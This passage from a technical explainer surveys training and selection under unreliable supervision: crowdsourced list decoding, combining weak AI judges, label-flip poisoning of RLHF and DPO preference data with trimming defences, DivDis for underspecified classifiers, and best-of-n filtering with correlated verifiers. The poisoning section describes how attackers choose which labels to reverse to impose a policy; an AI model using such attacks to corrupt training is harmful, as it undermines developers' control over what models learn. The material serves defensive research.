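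In general, the surviving accounts fall into clusters whose members differ on at most $\varepsilon n$ items. These clusters are the candidate set, and Meister and Valiant prove that their number does not depend on $n$. The proven upper limit on that number is around $2^{80}$ for $r=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, and nobody knows how close an adversary can get to it. But each trusted value tests every account at once, so about 300 trusted values are enough in this example, again ignoring constants.

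A rival account that is wrong about a fraction $f$ of the items passes $c$ random checks with probability $(1-f)^c$. If three rivals are each wrong about half of the items, the chance that any of them passes six checks is less than 5%. If they are each wrong about only 5% of the items, reaching the same confidence takes 80 checks, so an adversary does better by staying close to the truth.

The guarantee also allows an ε share of errors, and more data cannot remove them. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the only pattern excluded for each set of $r$ items is that all $r$ are false. Up to $r-1$ items could then be false, and finding them would take trusted values for a constant fraction of all $n$ items. This matters when a few items are far more important than the rest, such as three dangerous products out of 10,000.

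The fast algorithm never writes out the candidate set. When $r$ is 2, every pair of items has at least one excluded pattern, so for any item, one of its two possible values would fix the values of at least half of the other items. The algorithm provisionally assumes that every item has the opposite, less informative value, and checks a random sample. If 60 trusted values all agree with the assumption, it can accept the provisional answers, because 60 checks would fail to detect an error rate above 5% less than one time in twenty. If a check disagrees, the checked item has the informative value, which fixes at least half of the others, and the algorithm repeats the process on the remaining items. For larger $r$ it applies the same idea in several layers, and its running time is proportional to $n$. It needs more trusted data, about 15,000 values for $r=4$ by the rough formula, compared with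 300 for a method whose running time grows at least as fast as $n^r$.

In the theory, the verifier also determines which raters count as good. In Meister and Valiant's market research example, a company has product ratings from many kinds of customer but doesn't know which kind each rater is. It hires a few full-time students to rate some random products, and can then estimate the students' preferences for every product. If it hired pensioners instead, the same data would yield the pensioners' preferences, provided that pensioners made up a large enough share of the raters. Where raters disagree about values as well as facts, choosing the verifier therefore means choosing whose values the system will learn.

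### Combining AI verifiers of unknown quality

AI developers often replace human raters with models that judge other models' answers, and these judges vary widely in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines many such judges using very few correct labels. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 models scored them. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right.

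Weaver estimates how good each verifier is from how often the verifiers agree with one another. It turns each score into a yes or no and assumes that, once the correctness of an answer is fixed, the verifiers' errors are independent. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let $d_i$ be the rate at which verifier $i$ approves correct answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. This difference is positive for a useful verifier, zero for one that guesses, and negative for one that is worse than guessing. Under the independence assumption, the covariance of two verdicts is

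$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j.$$

If every $d_i$ changes sign, the products stay the same, so the agreement data cannot show which set of signs is right. For example, suppose half of the answers are correct and three verifiers each judge 80% of answers correctly. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. They would also agree 68% of the time if each were right only 20% of the time. The same data therefore fit both cases, and in the second, a verifier's approval is a sign that the answer is wrong.

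Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that methods of this type commonly assume that most verifiers are better than chance, and that the solution may not be unique otherwise. The methods therefore choose the solution in which most verifiers are useful. If most verifiers instead score wrong answers higher, perhaps because those answers are longer or more fluent, the methods choose the inverted solution, which treats these verifiers as the useful ones. Verifiers with a common bias also agree more often than independent ones would, which tends to inflate their estimated accuracy.

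Weaver discards some verifiers before estimating their accuracy. In one set of tests, dropping those that approved almost everything or almost nothing raised the average result from 79.4% to 85.2%. But the filter is based on how often a verifier approves, so one that approves half the answers, most of them incorrect, would pass.

Using a few trusted labels is a safer way to determine the signs, since each labelled answer tests both solutions. Weaver already uses labels from about 1% of the questions (roughly five to ten) to estimate π and set the cut-offs between yes and no. In another test, labels from 1% of the questions raised the average from 79.0% to 84.5%, and labels from 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labelling more than 5% brought no further improvement.

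### Poisoned preference data

Developers commonly train chatbots on comparisons, in which a person or model sees two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

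The comparisons can be unreliable even without an attacker. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as their own choice and asked them to justify it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This is evidence that people hold such preferences weakly, though it does not measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of which annotators to trust can therefore change what a model learns.

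*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training implicitly combines the preferences of hidden groups of raters using a voting rule called Borda count, which gives raters a reason to misreport what they prefer.

Bad labels also damage reward models more than accuracy, the usual measure of quality, reflects. Wu trained two reward models on data with randomly reversed labels. The gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and when 33% were reversed for the larger one. Yet at 10%, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The same number of errors did much more harm when concentrated on close comparisons, where people and models are least sure of their choices, than on easy ones.

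A deliberate attacker can choose which labels to corrupt. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed attackers who can only reverse existing labels, and proved a lower bound on the number of reversals needed. This bound is higher when the clean data conflict more strongly with the attacker's target. The paper also gives certificates that prove, in some cases, that no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed.

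The same three researchers propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The developer supplies an upper limit $K$ on the number of reversed labels, without knowing which ones were reversed. For the simple policies the theory covers, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount that the developer can calculate in advance. Trim removes the $K$ comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Soft-Trim keeps them but gives them less weight.

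The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons, with 30% of the labels reversed. Damage was measured by how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the most influential labels, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for Trim and 0.064 for Soft-Trim. Trimming helped much less against an attacker steering towards a particular policy. Adding it to DPO with a penalty for moving far from its starting point lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

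A defence of this kind works only when the dishonest share is well below half. After Trim removes 48,000 comparisons, 112,000 remain, and an attacker who knows the rule can make all its reversals among those, reversing 43% of them. The guarantee relies on each of these reversals having a smaller effect. But once $K$ is more than a third of the data, most of the remaining labels could be false, and at one half all of them could be. The guarantee also fails if there are more than $K$ reversals, while setting $K$ too high discards good data.

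Other methods assume different limits on corruption. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) treats bad labels as rare outliers whose share of the data must shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which covers several agents learning together, allows an attacker to corrupt a fixed fraction ε of the comparisons arbitrarily.

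Training can sometimes succeed far beyond such limits. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in reinforcement learning with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models tended to learn the wrong answers and generalized poorly. The most likely explanation is that useful knowledge from earlier training made up for the bad labels in the Qwen models. A developer cannot count on this for a new task without a trusted way to test the result.

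### Returning several policies

All of these preference-training defences return one policy. No published method appears to return several policies as protection against corrupted preference labels.

The closest existing method deals with uncertainty about how to weight several reward functions, not about which raters to trust. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2026) introduces PALM, an algorithm that takes reward functions such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness and returns a portfolio of policies in which at least one is nearly optimal for any choice of weights. PALM trains a new policy only when it cannot show that the existing ones cover some set of weights, and then removes policies that have become redundant. The proven limit on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of reward functions. PALM takes the reward functions as given, so if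 corrupted labels have distorted all of them, every policy in the portfolio may be bad.

The crowdsourcing results suggest a possible method for corrupted labels. A developer could sort raters into about 1/α groups, train a reward model and a policy on each group's comparisons, and use trusted comparisons to choose among them. Each trusted comparison would test all the reward models, so about 1,200 would be enough for a list of ten, as with the image classifiers.

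Sorting the raters is the difficult part. The datasets in the label-reversal studies list prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer, but do not record who made each choice. This resembles the first row of the table above, where each rater judges one item and no method can tolerate a dishonest majority. Recording rater identities would help only if each rater judged enough items to show which group they belonged to. The general method of Charikar and colleagues does not obviously avoid this problem. Fitting a simple reward model to comparisons is a linear classification task, and their method had no useful guarantee for a standard task of that kind.

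Choosing among reward models would also need a sensitive test, because Wu found that accuracy barely changes while the reward signal deteriorates. A developer can get more from each trusted label by using it where the candidates disagree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested this with an ensemble of preference models and 1,600 labelled comparisons, and concluded that disagreement is a useful guide to which comparisons most need a trusted label. Labelling a comparison on which all the candidates agree cannot help to choose between them, but it can reveal an error they all share, so the developer would still need to check some comparisons at random.

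## Training several classifiers that fit the same labels and choosing one

Several classifiers can fit the same data even when every label is correct. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could label each photograph by the animal or by the background, and either rule would get every training label right. The rules disagree only on a cow in the desert or a camel in a meadow, which the training set doesn't include. Machine learning researchers call such data *underspecified*.

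Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this example to introduce DivDis, a method that trains several classifiers to fit the same labels in different ways and then uses a few extra labels to pick one. They also note that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

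The candidates in such a case are the members of the *ε-optimal set*,

$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f:\ \mathcal L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\},$$

which contains every classifier $f$ whose expected loss on data like the training data is at most ε. When ε is small, the members give almost the same predictions on such data, so testing them on held-out training examples cannot separate them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that these sets are large in practice.

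The obvious remedy is to add the missing examples to the training data, such as photographs of cows in deserts. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), developers of large language models mostly rely on this approach, collecting larger and more varied datasets in the hope that they break up misleading combinations. It works only if the data happens to include the exceptions that matter.

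### Why an ordinary ensemble is a poor candidate set

An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains separately on the same data, usually from different random starting points. It may be a poor candidate set because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, so its members are likely to learn similar rules. If grass and sand are easier to recognize than cows and camels, all the networks are likely to classify images by their backgrounds.

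*A 6 or a 9?* (2025) describes findings that changing the random seed can produce models with identical test scores but different behaviour on unfamiliar data. However, these differences can be too small to produce a classifier that uses another feature. Lee and colleagues trained networks on artificial points with three coordinates. The separately trained networks all relied on a similar mix of the three, while the classifiers from DivDis relied on different coordinates.

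### The training objective

DivDis trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a classifier. It needs labelled *source data*, such as the cows on grass and camels on sand, and unlabelled *target data* from the setting where the classifier will work. The target data must include some of the unusual combinations. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i C_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i R_i,$$

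where $i$ and $j$ number the heads and the developer sets the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

The term $C_i$ is the cross-entropy loss of head $i$ on the source data, which is high when the head gives the correct label a low probability. It keeps every head accurate on the training labels.

The term $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data,

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

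Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the probability that head $i$ predicts label $a$ and head $j$ predicts label $b$ for the same image, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the separate probabilities of those predictions. The sum measures how far the joint distribution of the two predictions is from independence. Suppose the target data has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, one head's prediction gives no information about the other's, so the mutual information is zero. If both heads classify by background, it is one bit, the maximum for two labels.

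DivDis penalizes mutual information between the heads' predictions. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would be simpler, but one head could then give the opposite of the other's answer on every target image while relying on the same feature. Two such heads have a mutual information of one bit, the same as two identical heads, so DivDis penalizes both pairs equally.

Minimizing mutual information between heads does not rule out a head that answers "cow" for every target image, because a constant answer has zero mutual information with any other head. The regularizer $R_i$ prevents this by comparing how often head $i$ predicts each label on the target data with an expected frequency, typically that of the source labels. Altogether, a training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one.

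### Choosing where to label

After training, DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. The head that classifies the most of these correctly is selected. If one head has learned to recognize animals and the other backgrounds, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

These labels are shared checks, so relatively few are needed. For labels on randomly chosen images, Lee and colleagues use the formula that gave about 1,200 labels for ten image classifiers, setting $t$ to half of Δ, the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. This requires many labels when Δ is small. Suppose two heads agree on 90% of the target images, and the better one is right on 80% of the rest. Its overall advantage is only 6 percentage points, and for δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 2,430 labels.

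Most of those labels would be wasted on images where the heads agree. Labelling seven randomly chosen images where they disagree picks out the better head 97% of the time. Finding seven such images by labelling at random would take about 70 labels, which is far fewer than the general formula requires but ten times as many as labelling only the disagreements.

Choosing which images to label saves fewer labels when the heads disagree often. An animal classifier and a background classifier disagree on half of the images in a balanced target set, so labeling only images where they disagree just halves the number of labels needed. Random labels are already informative in this case because the heads were trained to differ.

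DivDis ranks images by how much the heads disagree. The images at the top of the ranking may be unrepresentative, and a head that is right about them could be wrong about a larger number of images with milder disagreement. Sampling at random from the disagreements avoids this risk.

A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling any target data. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and in the training data the digit always matched the vehicle. Lee and colleagues used a visualization method to highlight the regions that influenced each head, and on a single training image it showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew the task was to classify vehicles could pick the right head immediately.

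### What the 2022 experiments found

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the original training set, 240 of the 4,795 images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. Lee and colleagues removed these images so that the background predicted every label. The unlabelled target data still included all four combinations of bird and background. DivDis had two heads and normally used 16 target labels to choose between them. The measure was *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

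| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with target labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis without the regularizer | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The target labels raised the ensemble's result by only 1.2 points, because neither member was a good bird classifier. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from better coverage. The regularizer helped less consistently, adding about 5 points here and 4 on a language task but making no real difference on two tasks with celebrity photographs.

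With only four target labels, DivDis outperformed two fine-tuning methods that had 128. One method added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. Unlike DivDis, neither used the unlabelled target images, so the comparison reflects the benefit of that data as well as of choosing from a short list.

The results were weaker on the original version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which some examples break the link between the misleading feature and the label. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Just Train Twice had been tuned with labels for the misleading feature. When tuned for average accuracy instead, it scored 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. On the original Waterbirds,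 Just Train Twice scored 86.7% when tuned with those labels and 62.5% without them, while DivDis scored 85.6% and 81.0%. DivDis was thus most useful when the developer did not know which feature was misleading.

In the X-ray test, the probability that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose slightly among patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737. Even this improvement relied on some knowledge of which images showed a drain, because the researchers had selected the unlabelled images so that half did. DivDis did better at detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the training data, with an accuracy of 90.4% against 86.7% for the best competing method.

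### When the intended classifier is not on the list

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). D-BAT trains its classifiers one after another and rewards outright disagreement between them. In the experiments, an oracle always chose the best classifier, so any failure meant that none of the classifiers was good enough.

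Both methods depended heavily on the mix of unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the true and misleading features were unrelated in the target data, and D-BAT when they always pointed in opposite directions. With other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, because the training objective can favour a worse classifier. If 90% of the target cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree on 90% of the images, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Training can reduce this by replacing the animal classifier with a worse one that agrees less often with the background. A developer may not know the mix in advance, since measuring it requires the missing labels.

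Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best also lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets tested. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled data, which changed which network did better. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a more elaborate one. With the other set, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the elaborate one.

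Adding heads did not help here, although a longer list allowed a smaller error in the averaging problem. On the altered Waterbirds data with the second-best network, worst-group accuracy for DivDis was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and performance fell further with as many as 64 heads.

Diversity alone does not guarantee coverage. Suppose two target images both show cows, and three heads label them (cow, camel), (camel, cow) and (camel, camel). Any two heads agree on at most one image, so the heads are diverse, yet none labels more than half of the images correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with $2n-1$ heads on $n$ target images, so with 1,000 images a developer could have 1,999 diverse heads and none better than chance. In practice the heads do better because networks learn some rules more readily than others, but the intended rule may not be one of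 those.

This happened in the original experiments. Lee and colleagues built images from four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label on its own, and trained four heads. The best head for handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate when tested on digits alone. Photographs of objects were the hardest of the four. Guessing gives 50% on them and the upper limit was 68.7%, but the best head reached only 53.4%, so the list of four heads was practically missing one of the four possible rules.

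DivDis also assumes that the training labels are ambiguous but correct. Suppose an attacker adds a few images of cows in the desert to the training data and labels them as camels. The background rule still fits every label but the animal rule no longer does, so the cross-entropy term pushes every head towards the background rule. A small number of false labels can therefore take the intended classifier off the list. If only a fraction α of the labels were reliable, a method would have to let each head fit only that share of them, as in list-decodable learning. That would admit many more classifiers, and the objective would have to find the right ones among them.

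### From classifiers to reward models

Preference data is similarly underspecified, since raters may have liked an answer for its accuracy, its length or its politeness. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models to jointly reproduce the split in raters' votes. The eight models ranked new answers clearly differently, but adding models beyond about six brought little benefit. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a reward model's heads different from one another by penalizing each head for moving away from its own random starting point. It uses the heads to measure uncertainty while collecting preference data, and does not select one.

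The closest successor to DivDis is HyRe, which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, developed for reward models. It attaches 100 heads to one network and adds a different fixed, random function to the output of each. There is no explicit diversity term and no need for unlabelled target data during training. A user then labels a few comparisons, and head $k$ gets a weight of

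$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is its number of mistakes. Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, so the final score is a weighted average dominated by the heads that fit the user's labels best.

On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. A plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. Weighting the heads using five labels per test set raised this to 88.5%, and using ten raised it to 89.7%. The best possible weights, which the researchers found by using the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, so the heads could be combined considerably better than they were with ten labels.

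In other tests, HyRe was limited by the range of its heads. Adapting them to a dataset about harmlessness raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a reward model trained directly on such data reached 73.3%. On four datasets where the inputs had changed, such as wildlife photographs from new locations, HyRe did no better than a plain average. Its developers suspect that the behaviour needed was outside the heads' range.

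A method that doesn't need target data can also lack the information needed to distinguish useful differences between classifiers from useless ones. To help detect unfamiliar inputs, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and trains the heads to label the sharp images correctly but make different predictions on the blurred ones. Blurring affects animals and backgrounds alike, so there is no particular reason for one head to become an animal classifier.

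Other researchers try to train a single good reward model. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use the same kinds of data as DivDis, labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They train the model so that its internal representations of the two are hard to tell apart. For a reward model trained on English preferences and tested on translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, this raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%.

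The same approach would not resolve the cow and camel problem. If the target data is balanced, a representation that records only the background contains equal shares of grass and sand in both datasets, and one that records only the animal contains equal shares of cows and camels in both. Both representations meet the requirement, so the method gives no basis for choosing the right one.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that differences between raters can sometimes separate intended features from misleading ones. Among other conditions, every rater must respond to all the intended features, and no misleading feature may influence all the raters. If every rater prefers longer answers, the ratings cannot show whether length is part of quality, so a trusted label or prior knowledge is needed to decide.

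### Choosing among models that already exist

A developer can often skip the training stage, because public repositories hold more than a million models. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) describes CODA, a method for choosing among existing classifiers. It first treats the candidates' combined prediction for each input as provisionally correct and uses this to estimate which classes each candidate tends to confuse. It then repeatedly selects for labeling the input whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best. On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels.

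*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that write text. Its method, Select-LLM, finds the question on which the candidates most likely to be best give the least similar responses, and obtains a reference answer to it. Each candidate then gains weight according to how closely its response matches the reference. In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models, Select-LLM needed up to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest competing strategy.

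An algorithm that chooses which examples to label can also do worse than random labelling. On CoLA, a language task with classes of unequal size, CODA's accumulated error over the first 100 labels was 6.1 times that of random labelling. Kay and colleagues traced this to CODA overestimating how balanced the classes were. After about 70 labels, it chose a model that gave the same answer for every input.

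CODA's starting point is also a concern when most of the candidates may be wrong. If nine out of ten classifiers rely on the background, their combined prediction will too, and the one classifier that relies on the animal will start with a low estimated accuracy. Trusted labels can correct this, but some of them will be used to undo the majority's error.

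## Sampling many answers and filtering them with an imperfect verifier

A language model can produce a candidate set for a single question by answering it many times. In *best-of-n* sampling, a verifier then chooses one of the answers. The verifier may be a suite of tests for a computer program, a script that checks whether the final number is right, or another AI model acting as a judge. These verifiers are practical to run on every answer, but they make more mistakes than a trusted expert would.

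In the simplest version, the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the pipeline returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier rejects every answer, the pipeline returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

### The limit on success

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often this works on a given question. Suppose the pipeline draws $N$ independent answers, each correct with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, its *false acceptance rate*. An answer is both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$, and the overall probability that it is accepted is $s=a+f(1-p)$.

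Picking an accepted answer at random is the same as checking the answers in random order and returning the first one that passes. At least one answer passes with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, and an answer that passes is correct with probability $a/s$. The chance of success is therefore

$$S=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

If $p=0.1$, $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, then $a=0.09$ and $s=0.135$. Ten samples include a correct answer 65% of the time, but the pipeline returns a correct answer only 51% of the time. Drawing more samples moves the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change $a/s$, so the success rate never exceeds 67%. For a harder question with $p=0.01$, the limit falls to 15%.

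| Samples | Coverage, $p=0.1$ | Success, $p=0.1$ | Coverage, $p=0.01$ | Success, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 67% | 63% | 15% |

The limit is easier to understand as odds:

$$\frac{a}{s-a}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}.$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 18 in this example. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, or 67%, while odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or 15%. Raising the limit to 90% when $p$ is 0.01 would require a ratio of 891, which means a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%. So a verifier that works well on moderately hard questions can be nearly useless on very hard ones, where a pipeline most needs many samples.

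For a fixed $p$, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it is the first to pass or the fiftieth, so the pipeline can stop at the first acceptance. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there gave about the same success as using the whole budget and cost 5 to 25% less.

With only one candidate, filtering can only lower the success rate, from $p$ to $\tau p$. Iyengar found this with an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt at each, but only 25.1% after an AI verifier filtered those attempts, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the pipeline had nothing to return in their place.

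The formula applies to a single question, so using it with a success rate averaged over many questions can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

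The false acceptance rate also depends on which model writes the answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. This is plausibly because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A developer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure $f$ again.

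### Why checking again helps less than expected

Running a verifier several times filters out more wrong answers, but it helps less when the verifier's errors are correlated. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a pipeline that returns an answer only if it passes all $k$ checks. In the main example, half of the answers are correct, correct answers always pass, and a wrong answer passes a single check 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, only 0.24% of the wrong answers would pass five checks, and 99.8% of the returned answers would be correct. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, only 95.3% of the returned answers are correct, so the share that is wrong is about 20 times higher than independence predicts.

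The correlation arises because some wrong answers are more convincing to this verifier than others. The first check removes mostly the unconvincing ones, and 51% of the wrong answers that survive it also pass the second check. Each check leaves a larger share of convincing errors, so the pass rate rises to 62% on the third check, 69% on the fourth and 74% on the fifth.

Some errors may get past the verifier every time. If a share $b$ of the wrong answers always passes, then even with unlimited checks the fraction of surviving answers that are correct cannot exceed

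$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

With $b=0.1$, this limit is 91% when half of the original answers are correct, but only 53% when a tenth of them are.

Extra checks can also lower the share of surviving answers that are correct, even when the verifier favours correct answers on average, because real verifiers sometimes reject correct answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct and each correct answer passes a check with probability 0.8, while a fifth of the wrong answers always pass and the rest never do. After one check, 80% of the surviving answers are correct. This falls to 62% after five checks and 35% after ten, because each check after the first removes some correct answers but no wrong ones. Han proves that the long-run effect depends on whether answers that almost always pass are more common among the correct answers or the wrong ones.

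A developer can measure the correlation by running the verifier twice on a sample of known wrong answers and counting how often the second verdict repeats the first. The wrong answers should come from the model that will supply the candidates, because a verifier may catch most errors but still miss the ones this model tends to make.

False rejections also cluster on particular tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, 88 to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every candidate for their task, good or bad. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs did this. Drawing more candidates doesn't help on such a task, because the pipeline will never return anything.

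### Panels of AI judges

Using several different judges ought to reduce the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and Kohli scored them against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

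$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx 2.2.$$

The result stays below $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, however many judges with this correlation are on the panel. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The shared difficulty of the items explained little of the shortfall on the main task.

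Han advises using more independent checks rather than extra ones, such as verifiers from another model family or ones that use tools or different evidence. Changing the model family may not help much. Kohli's panel already covered seven families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that changes of family, prompt style or training seed do not eliminate shared errors. The ten judges in its main test were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Running a program or looking up a fact is more promising, since the result does not depend on how convincing the answer looks to a language model.

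A majority vote can also lower accuracy outright. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. These replace τ and $f$ in the formula for the limit, so the odds that an accepted answer is correct are proportional to $T_k/F_k$. Iyengar shows that $k$ judges give a lower limit than one judge exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

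that is, when the vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

For example, suppose 60% of the wrong answers each convince 75% of judges, and the other 40% each convince 5%. A single judge then accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A large panel accepts 60% of them, because every answer that convinces most judges wins the vote. If 90% of the correct answers convince all judges and 10% convince none, the panel and a single judge both accept 90% of the correct answers. With $p=0.4$, the limit on success falls from 56% for a single judge to 50% for the panel. If every correct answer instead convinced 60% of judges, a large panel would accept all the correct answers, while a single judge would accept 60% of them. The limit would then rise from 46% to 53% with the panel, even though more wrong answers pass.

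Iyengar looked for the effect in the data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released with Weaver. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight AI judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The limit fell on 61% of the problems, but overall success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, with nine judgments in place of one.

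On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges shared fewer of their mistakes. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Whether a panel is worth the extra calls therefore depends on the questions, and a developer has to test it on a sample of questions with known answers.

### Verdicts with random errors

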